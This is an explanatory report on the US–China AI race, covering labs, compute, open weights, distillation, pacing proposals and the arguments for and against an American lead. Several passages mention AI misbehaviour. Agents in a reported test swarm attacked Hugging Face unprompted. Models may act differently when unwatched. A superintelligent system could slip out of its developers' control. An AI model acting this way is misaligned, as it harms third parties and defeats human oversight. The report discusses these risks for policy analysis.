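# The US–China AI race: whether being ahead or behind changes safety and policy

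## The American and Chinese labs and the dispute about them

The US–China AI race is the competition between American and Chinese companies, and between their governments, to build the most capable AI systems and win users for them worldwide. American companies have led since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Chinese companies were estimated to be years behind at first and, more recently, months behind. People disagree about the value of the lead. Many American officials treat it as a national security asset, while other people, many of them worried about AI safety, think that talk of a race gives both countries a reason to hurry a dangerous technology.

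Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given date. Rankings can change within months. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on standard tests, ranked it third in the world that month. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. The lead, or gap, is the time between an American model reaching some level of capability and the first Chinese model matching it.

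### The companies

Five American developers matter most in this report. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Anthropic makes Claude. Google builds its Gemini models at Google DeepMind. Meta, which owns Facebook, has a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Elon Musk's xAI, which some sources now list as SpaceXAI, makes Grok. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases on the industry, believes these five had more computing capacity than any other AI developers in 2025 and 2026. But it says in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that it began with American firms partly because it knows them better.

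Three of the Chinese developers are large technology companies supported by other businesses: Alibaba (online shopping, and the Qwen models), ByteDance (TikTok, and the chatbot Doubao) and Tencent (the messaging app WeChat). The other four are startups. DeepSeek is the most famous abroad. Moonshot makes Kimi, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) makes the GLM models, and MiniMax makes the video generator Hailuo and a companion app called Talkie.

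Epoch AI estimates in *Leading AI companies* that six of the Chinese companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The table shows annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, as of September 2026. Its figures come from Epoch AI's estimates, which Zhang (张) reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, and from the research firm Rhodium Group's estimates, which the Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026).

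| Company | Country | Best-known models or products | Annualized AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude | about $65 billion |
| OpenAI | US | GPT, ChatGPT | about $40 billion |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao | about $4 billion |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | about $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | GLM | about $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | about $1 billion |
| MiniMax | China | Hailuo, Talkie | about $0.8 billion |
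| DeepSeek | China | R1, V4 | $0.5 billion (Rhodium) to $1 billion (Epoch AI) |

The two sets of estimates differ only on DeepSeek, but their agreement elsewhere is weaker confirmation than it looks, since both probably rest on the same company statements and press reports. Zhipu's figure, for example, is what the company told its investors. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of model access to other businesses, so the true ratio is somewhat higher than 10%. The American revenue it is measured against is also growing quickly. Based on the figures in Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August.

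Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, so a shortage of users does not explain the difference. But Chinese consumer apps charge little. Zhang gives the price of the standard Hailuo plan as 55 yuan, around $8, compared with a starting price of $20 for ChatGPT's Plus subscription. About 6% of the people who used MiniMax's apps in the first nine months of 2025 paid for them, roughly the same share as for ChatGPT, and the company's gross margin on that business was only 4.7%.

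### Compute

Compute means the chips and computing time that a developer uses to train a model and run it for customers. In an idealized case, a lab with 100,000 chips can finish a training run in one month that would take a lab with 10,000 of the same chips ten months, leaving the first lab nine months to try something else. Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

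The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit that argues for making AI safe even if that means slowing down. The gap in annual spending is smaller. In Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026), Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright project that 13 Chinese firms will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, compared with about $800 billion of data centre investment in the United States. The two gaps can differ because the first is in computing power already in place and the second is in a single year's spending.

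Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, as Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, whereas Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to companies that own chips. Despite renting, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion by Epoch AI's count, almost as much as the six Chinese companies in the table together earn from AI in a year.

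More money alone would not close that difference, because the Chinese companies have trouble buying chips. Rhodium Group found that Tencent cut its capital spending in 2025 when it could not get enough of them, while Alibaba, which can produce its own chips and has better access to data centres abroad, did not have to. In *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, Epoch AI concluded from the advertisements of six Chinese developers that the labs still rely on Nvidia hardware while they explore domestic alternatives. The Chinese state is also unlikely to make up the shortfall directly. Rhodium Group expects state-led investment to go more to chipmaking than to the labs, which leaves startups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek dependent on stock market sentiment.

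### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine what it produces in response to an input. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls a model "open-weight" if anyone may download, use and modify its weights for free. Few developers also publish their training data and code. With a closed model, customers send each question to the developer's servers and pay for the answer. Most leading American models are closed, while most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models.

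A company that publishes a model's weights can quickly lose most of the model's traffic to competitors, as happened in a case that Zhang takes from Epoch AI's research. On 26 August 2026 Zhipu put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach many companies' models, and published the weights at the same time. Within hours, other companies had downloaded the weights and were selling the same model. Zhipu had 12 competitors after a day and 26 by 15 September, and eight of the 26 charged less than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, even as total use of the model grew.

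Open release spreads a model quickly but earns its developer little. On OpenRouter, Chinese models process 46.4% of the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and American models 35.7%, yet Exame reports that Anthropic takes more than half of the money spent there with 14.8% of the tokens. OpenRouter is one marketplace, popular with programmers who shop around, so its shares don't measure worldwide use.

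The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, says in *Two Loops* (2026) that it is an open question whether China prefers its approach for strategic reasons or adopted it out of necessity. Some Chinese labs are already trying to recover revenue. For example, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate commercial agreement.

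People cannot always run open-weight models at home. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives the example of Kimi K3 in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview with the think tank's president (Froman and McGuire, 2026). He says the model is too large for an ordinary computer and needs specialised chips, nearly all of which come from American firms. He also says the main safety objection to open release is that anyone who has the weights can fairly easily remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back.

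### Distillation and pacing

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a lab that wants its model to be better at algebra can send a million algebra problems to a rival's model and train its own model to reproduce the worked answers. 80,000 Hours compares this to copying a top student's worked solutions, which also teaches the copier how the student thinks. The technique is common, and American labs use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service, which the leading American labs and the White House accuse Chinese companies of doing on a massive scale. The labs have a financial interest in the matter, since they lose business to cheap imitations. Distillation is one part of fast-following, which covers everything a trailing lab gains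 from the leader's work, including its published research.

Pacing means slowing the growth of model capability so that safety work can keep up. A lab would be pacing itself if it could start training its next model in March but waited until June because its testers had not yet worked out whether the current model behaves the same way when nobody appears to be watching. Pacing is difficult for the American labs because a Chinese competitor might use those three months to catch up.

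### A short chronology

- October 2022: The US government introduced its first export controls on advanced chips, rules that restrict their sale to China, as Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls in the South China Morning Post, a newspaper that Alibaba owns.
- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones and cheaper, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its stock market value in one day.
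- July 2026: Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the 16th and published its weights on the 27th.
- September 2026: Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked AI companies to coordinate on the speed of progress and governments to cooperate.
- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that day, and the rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
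- 19 November 2026: Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* recounts.

The new chip rule and the summit fell in the same week, but neither government cancelled the meeting. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on his return that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, and that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against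 dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

### The dispute in three questions

Bessent and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, think an American lead is worth protecting. Sacks has said of the American margin that "every month counts". Their view assumes that it matters a great deal which country's companies, and which government behind them, have the strongest AI systems. Someone whose main fear is that developers will lose control of these systems may care less about a lab's nationality than about how carefully it works.

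Whether a lead improves safety depends on how the developer uses it. A developer that is months ahead could use some of that time for testing and still be first, or it could use all of it to work on the next model, with a close rival as its excuse.

Whether the American lead can be protected is a separate question from how much it matters. Washington can restrict China's access to chips, and American companies can refuse Chinese customers or try to stop distillation. McGuire wants to cut Chinese labs off from American computing power altogether. Jensen Huang, as head of Nvidia, argued for selling them more chips so that Chinese developers would keep using American technology, a policy that would also benefit Nvidia's chip business.

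## The case for keeping an American lead

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, make the fullest argument for keeping the American lead. They expect AI far more powerful than today's within a few years. They think it will bring military and economic power to the country that has it, that whoever builds it first will shape the rules for everyone else, and that a close race makes developers careless. Trump and his Treasury secretary, Bessent, also want to stay ahead of China, but they want to keep the whole lead, while Amodei wants to use some of it to slow down.

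### Why a lead would matter

The argument for keeping a lead starts with the claim that very powerful AI is close. If it were thirty years away, a lead of a few months in 2026 would hardly matter, because each country would have time to overtake the other more than once. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says it is much closer, based on scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI models to improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. If these laws hold for another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI systems that can do the work of millions of brilliant people at once. As evidence of rapid progress, he notes that models could barely write a coherent line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at the major AI companies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, also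 forecasts such systems by 2028. These forecasts come from people who sell AI, and anyone who doubts the date has less reason to worry about a lead of months.

Amodei then argues that AI of this kind would become the main source of military and economic power. He imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses. Its government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence, and still have 60 million for science and everything else. He says a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, but he doesn't explain how he arrived at three years.

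Anthropic gives a more concrete example, Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The same skill at finding bugs is useful to an attacker. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before American defenders had anything similar. Anthropic also expects AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a country ahead in AI would pull ahead in those fields too.

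The claim about rules is harder to test. Anthropic says that the political system in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape how the rest of the world uses it. The reason is partly commercial, since customers who build on a model also take on its developer's choices. For example, if the best model refuses to pick out protesters from photographs, police forces that rely on it have to identify them some other way. Anthropic also points out that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this limit. People disagree about how much weight this should carry in judging Chinese labs, which is a separate moral question.

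Finally, Anthropic argues that a close race discourages caution. If Chinese labs are just behind, American companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Amodei said something similar in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, after DeepSeek released R1. Opponents of AI laws had argued that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". This concern is a reason to want a wide lead, even though a narrow one might satisfy a government that wanted only the best weapons, provided that developers with a comfortable lead use it for safety.

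### From "Situational Awareness" to Anthropic's paper

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put most of these claims together in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays published in June 2024. He argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, that systems well beyond human ability would follow quickly, and that these would give the country that had them a decisive military advantage. He also thought that a two-year lead would let American developers use some of that time to make their systems safe, while a two-month lead would leave them no margin.

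Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" followed in October 2024. Most of the essay is about the good AI could do, for example in medicine, but he also proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of AI chips and keep them from its rivals. The coalition would then have military superiority and could win over other countries by offering them a share of AI's benefits.

He kept the plan in his June 2026 essay and added conditions for membership. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other, deny them to adversaries, reject AI-powered repression, and coordinate their safety rules. Countries that are not "naturally aligned" could join later if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would.

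Anthropic had already made the argument about chips in Senate testimony, where Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

In *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The company instead describes a continuing contest on four fronts: which countries build the most capable models, which use AI best at home, whose AI the world economy runs on, and which stay politically stable while their economies change. Anthropic considers the models most important, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster and selling them more cheaply.

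Anthropic thinks a lead can last because an advantage in chips compounds. A lab with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more ways to train models efficiently and gets more out of each chip. Once AI models do much of the research themselves, a lab with more chips can also run more of these AI researchers. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese labs stay close by smuggling American chips, renting them in overseas data centres and distilling American models.

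The two scenarios for 2028 differ in whether Washington acts on this.

| | America well ahead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| What Washington does | Closes gaps in the chip controls, disrupts distillation and promotes American AI at home and abroad | Leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls |
| Gap between the best models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months at most |
| World market | Chinese firms compete only in a few autocracies | Chinese models and data centres win customers on price, especially in poorer countries |
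| Cyber security | Better AI helps the US and its allies keep Chinese hackers out | Chinese military hackers get into more infrastructure in the US and most other countries |
| Rules for AI | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments shape them |

In one scenario, America is well ahead, and Chinese labs take until 2029 or 2030 to match a breakthrough that American labs released in 2028. Anthropic says this lead would give democracies time to set rules and make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety. In the other scenario, China's models are slightly worse than American ones, but China puts them to work more quickly in its economy and armed forces.

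A lead of 12 to 24 months would be much longer than the one America has. In May, Anthropic put the gap at "at least several months". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* later estimated it at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese labs could not fast-follow at all. Ending all fast-following, including the use of published research, would so extend the lead only to the lower end of Anthropic's range. Anthropic is also counting on tighter chip controls.

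Anthropic makes three requests of policymakers:

- Close the loopholes in the chip controls. This means more money for enforcement against smuggling, limits on Chinese use of foreign data centres, and tighter rules on chipmaking equipment.
- Restrict access to American models and deter distillation, for example with a law that makes clear that unauthorised distillation is illegal. Anthropic also wants it to be easier for American labs to share information about such activity with each other and with the government.
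- Promote American AI abroad, so that other countries build on American chips and models before Chinese companies can win them as customers.

The US government has since acted on part of the first request. In May, American export law covered selling chips but not renting out remote access to them. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule targeted those rentals.

The scenarios illustrate Anthropic's argument but are weak evidence for it. Anthropic assigns them no probabilities, and American policy decides the outcome in both. There is no scenario in which Washington tightens every control and China still catches up using its own chips. There is also none in which America gets its two-year lead and then loses control of its own AI systems, although Amodei has warned about that danger.

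### Trump and Bessent: keep all of it

Amodei published his call for slower progress on 12 September 2026. The next day, reporters asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He said the government could put up guardrails but did not name any. He blamed "negative forces" for raising fears of things he said would not happen. Later that day he denied downplaying the risks and said AI would do far more good than harm.

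Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). According to a Chinese account of the same speech, 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), he ranked this above job losses and safety concerns. He also said that China was willing to talk about AI only because America was ahead, which he took as another reason to keep the lead.

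On 8 September he went further at an event held by Breitbart News, a conservative American outlet. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He added that the large American defence budget would not protect the country if China pulled away. He concluded, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

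If falling behind would be a final defeat, every month of delay is dangerous. And if the harms that people warn about "won't happen", as Trump said, slowing down has no benefit. This position is consistent, but it depends heavily on the belief that those harms won't happen. Someone who sees a serious chance of losing control of AI has two disasters to compare, and may accept a slightly higher risk of falling behind to avoid losing control.

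Bessent accepts some safety work. In September he told a House committee that the administration had spent six months on a framework for what he called "the optimal growth rate", which would account for both innovation and security (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). In November he described a dialogue in which the American and Chinese governments would compare how they test models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. But the dialogue included no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

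The administration has also been less strict about chips than its talk of winning suggests. In mid-September, NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* described Trump as open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best. His administration had also held back from sanctioning Chinese companies that distil American models, partly because China can restrict exports of the rare earths that American missile and drone makers need. Amodei has asked for tighter chip controls than Trump has, even though Amodei wants to slow down and Trump does not.

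### Amodei: use it to slow down

Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also argues that American companies must improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons. One is that AI progress has sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. The other is a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the website Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

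He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, so researchers could learn from them if they had time. He believes spending an extra year or two on making AI systems reliably do what people intend would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

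Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order. In the first, every leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Amodei wants governments to require it of Anthropic's competitors.

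Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Governments would need to help, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can break competition law. The last step would be an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei calls the rivalry with China the hardest dilemma. Each side has so much to gain by cheating that an agreement would need very strict checks, which could take years to build, according to a Reuters report relayed in Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge avertismentele privind pericolele AI şi spune că riscurile sunt exagerate*.

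Until then, Amodei accepts a limit on how far democracies can slow down. He writes that pacing will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). If American companies slow by more than that lead, he says, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

Suppose American labs have a six-month lead and Chinese labs continue at the same speed. American labs could delay their progress by a total of four months and still be two months ahead, but an eight-month delay would put them two months behind. With an 18-month lead, they could delay by a year and still be six months ahead. Chinese labs might slow down without American models to learn from, in which case American labs could delay longer without losing their lead.

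The example shows why Amodei treats chip controls as part of a safety plan. He wants an extra year or two for safety research, but the current lead is about half a year. By his reasoning, America could slow down that much only with a much longer lead or a deal with China. He therefore urges democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible".

Supporters of Trump think the US would lose the race under the same plan. Within days, Leavy (2026) took the president's side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei answers that a coordinated slowdown would not give up the American lead, because companies would slow down only as much as the lead allows.

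### Do the labs profit from what they urge?

Critics suspect that the labs are asking for policies that would make them richer. The labs would lose less business to cheap imitations, and in Anthropic's preferred scenario Chinese firms give up nearly the whole world market. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has accused Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to win regulations that would hurt developers of open models.

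Some of the critics are in Trump's camp, including David Sacks, who told the labs to slow down if they wanted to but to stop presenting their interest in it as selfless, according to reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*. He pointed out that they could be legally liable if their products caused a serious cyberattack. Amodei and other executives have asked for an exemption from competition law so that they can coordinate on safety, which a sceptic would see as the largest companies in a market asking for permission to make agreements with each other.

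The best reply is that people outside the labs reach similar conclusions. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want a longer American lead to allow more time to manage risks and to strengthen America's position in negotiations. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. Bessent warned Congress against regulatory capture, in which the big labs would shape the rules to suit themselves, but he told the same hearing that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have AI.

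Some of Anthropic's proposals would also cost it money. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory outside testing of powerful models, including Claude, and for the government to have the power to block their release. In September 2025 the company tightened its rules on who may use its models, and Chhabra says it went further than any other leading developer. Mandatory testing could still help Anthropic if smaller competitors found it harder to pay for, so the cost doesn't prove good faith.

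The objection is stronger against some of Anthropic's requests than others. Chip controls also have supporters with nothing to sell. But when Anthropic asks the government to promote American AI abroad, it is asking for help with its own sales, and the benefit to security can't be separated from the benefit to the company. Its motives are a good reason to check its claims about Chinese labs against other people's figures, but they don't show whether its argument is right or wrong.

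### A lead in what?

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need to be able to defend themselves. But he objects that nobody has said what America should lead in, by how much or for how long. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories and more AI in daily use. A company could take first place in September and lose it in October.

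Bauschard thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one country can do to the other. It would be serious, for example, if China could attack American weapons through their software and America could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. It would matter much less if a Chinese model moved up one place on a general ranking. Amodei warns that China could dominate democracies with AI-driven drones. Bauschard answers that a better model does not produce drones by itself, because somebody still has to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the aircraft to the battlefield.

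Bauschard adds that a very large American lead could itself be dangerous. If Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough, they might act against Taiwan or try to sabotage the American effort while they still could. He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming it would obey the Chinese government. This second charge is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would also risk losing control, and that military domination is the danger if they avoid it.

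Anthropic's answer to "lead in what" is the capability of the best models, because it expects capable models to speed up progress in the other fields. Mythos Preview also provides the kind of example Bauschard asks for, a particular skill that one side could use against the other. His point about factories is harder to answer, although Anthropic treats adoption and distribution as separate fronts, so it does not think only models matter.

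The lead can also be measured in chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, though 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16. Parrack argues that compute turns into labour as AI improves, so a country with nine times the chips can run many more AI researchers, and many more AI workers across its economy and, if necessary, its military. A lead in chips is easier to measure than a place in a ranking, and it does not disappear when a competitor releases a new model.

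How large a lead America needs, and for how long, remains an open question. Anthropic says that a lead of 12 to 24 months would be "enormously advantageous", but it does not work out how many months safety testing needs or how large a gap would affect a war. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None of them had a clear answer, and they seemed to assume that more is always better. That assumption is a serious problem for Amodei's version of the argument, because he wants to use up the lead at some point. If America must always be as far ahead as possible, no lead will ever look large enough to use up, and Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

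## The case against treating AI as a race with China

Critics of the race framing make three arguments. Some say that talk of a race helps to create one. Some say that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, would endanger even the country that won. Qian says that Washington will never feel far enough ahead to slow down. A reader could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others. For example, someone who is sure that China is racing can still think that winning would be a disaster.

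### Does talk of a race create one?

Researchers were worried about describing AI development as a race well before ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of this rhetoric from those of an actual race. They were concerned that either could encourage careless work on safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real events, including China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI, and looked for other ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation.

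Suppose American officials announce that their country is racing for global dominance in AI. Chinese officials who had thought of AI mainly as a way to raise factory output now have a reason to see it as a threat, so they spend more on frontier models. American officials then cite this spending as proof that they were right.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, went further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). He wrote that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he found that almost nobody outside the West promoted the stronger versions of the story. He thought there was a real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental tasks, but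 that it was mostly among American companies. He made the same case in The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy, under the headline *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors for Transformer, sets out the evidence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with demographic problems, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 has only a cautious line about exploring paths to general AI. The Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a serious state project would probably require. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, including from its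 stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

China's planning documents are better evidence of its intentions than its AI spending is. Chinese labs have had trouble buying advanced chips since 2022, so low spending could mean that they don't want to race or that they can't. A government wouldn't announce a secret military project in a published economic plan, but such a project would still need a great many chips.

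Transformer also describes who has gained from the idea of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's 2025 AI plan, citing the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster and to relax copyright rules on training data.

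Trump's policy followed the same pattern. He cancelled Biden's basic safety reporting rules in one of his first acts in office, and six months later the White House published an AI plan called "Winning the Race" (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). The idea of a race is also common among people who build the models. In *Chinese AI*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, the host describes policy discussions with technical staff at frontier labs who assumed that China would never slow down. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls that belief one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries.

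People who want to keep the lead can answer that China's abilities matter more than its plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A lab that follows a few months behind can produce a dangerous model whether or not its government has decided to race, and a government that ignores AGI now may change its mind when it sees what American models can do, as Aschenbrenner expected China's government to do. Companies can profit from a warning about China even if the warning is true. The American alarm also had a real basis, since it began in 2017 when China's State Council published its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

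This is a good answer to the claim that the race is a fiction. It doesn't excuse using China as an argument against almost any safety rule, which Transformer documents in detail. The claim that talking about a race will cause one is harder to judge. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the opening line of Trump's plan, about a race for global dominance, made life difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's experience, and the American chip controls would have alarmed Chinese officials however politely Americans talked. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue more carefully that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

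### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the USCC advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds to this kind of proposal. It accepts the assumptions of people who want to race and argues that, if those assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

The argument assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over even a nuclear-armed rival, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The advantage would also have to come suddenly. If it came gradually, rivals could keep up with their own projects or interfere before the leader became too strong.

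**A race could lead to war.** Nuclear deterrence works because even a country that expected to win a war would not risk losing a major city. If American superintelligence could destroy China's nuclear weapons before China launched them, Chinese leaders would lose that protection. They would have to act before the system was finished, and they might decide that a limited attack on American data centres and chip factories, through hacking or with conventional weapons, was less risky than waiting. In one war game about AI competition, countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

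Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which America might race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then China isn't racing, and America has no reason to.
- America might hide its project. But the data centres, energy use and supply chains would be hard to conceal, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China might hold off because it thinks it can win. But then the race is so close that America has no spare time for safety work.

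Spies create a further problem. If China can steal the research, America's lead disappears. If it can't, China has more reason to attack.

**Loss of control.** Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent system. They argue that the danger is greater if such a system would give a decisive advantage, for two reasons. A system that could defeat any army would be impossible to stop by force if it began to act against its developers' wishes. It would also have to improve extremely fast to get so far ahead of every other AI system, so researchers would have little time to replace control methods that had worked on weaker models. A race adds pressure to move people and chips from safety research to capability research.

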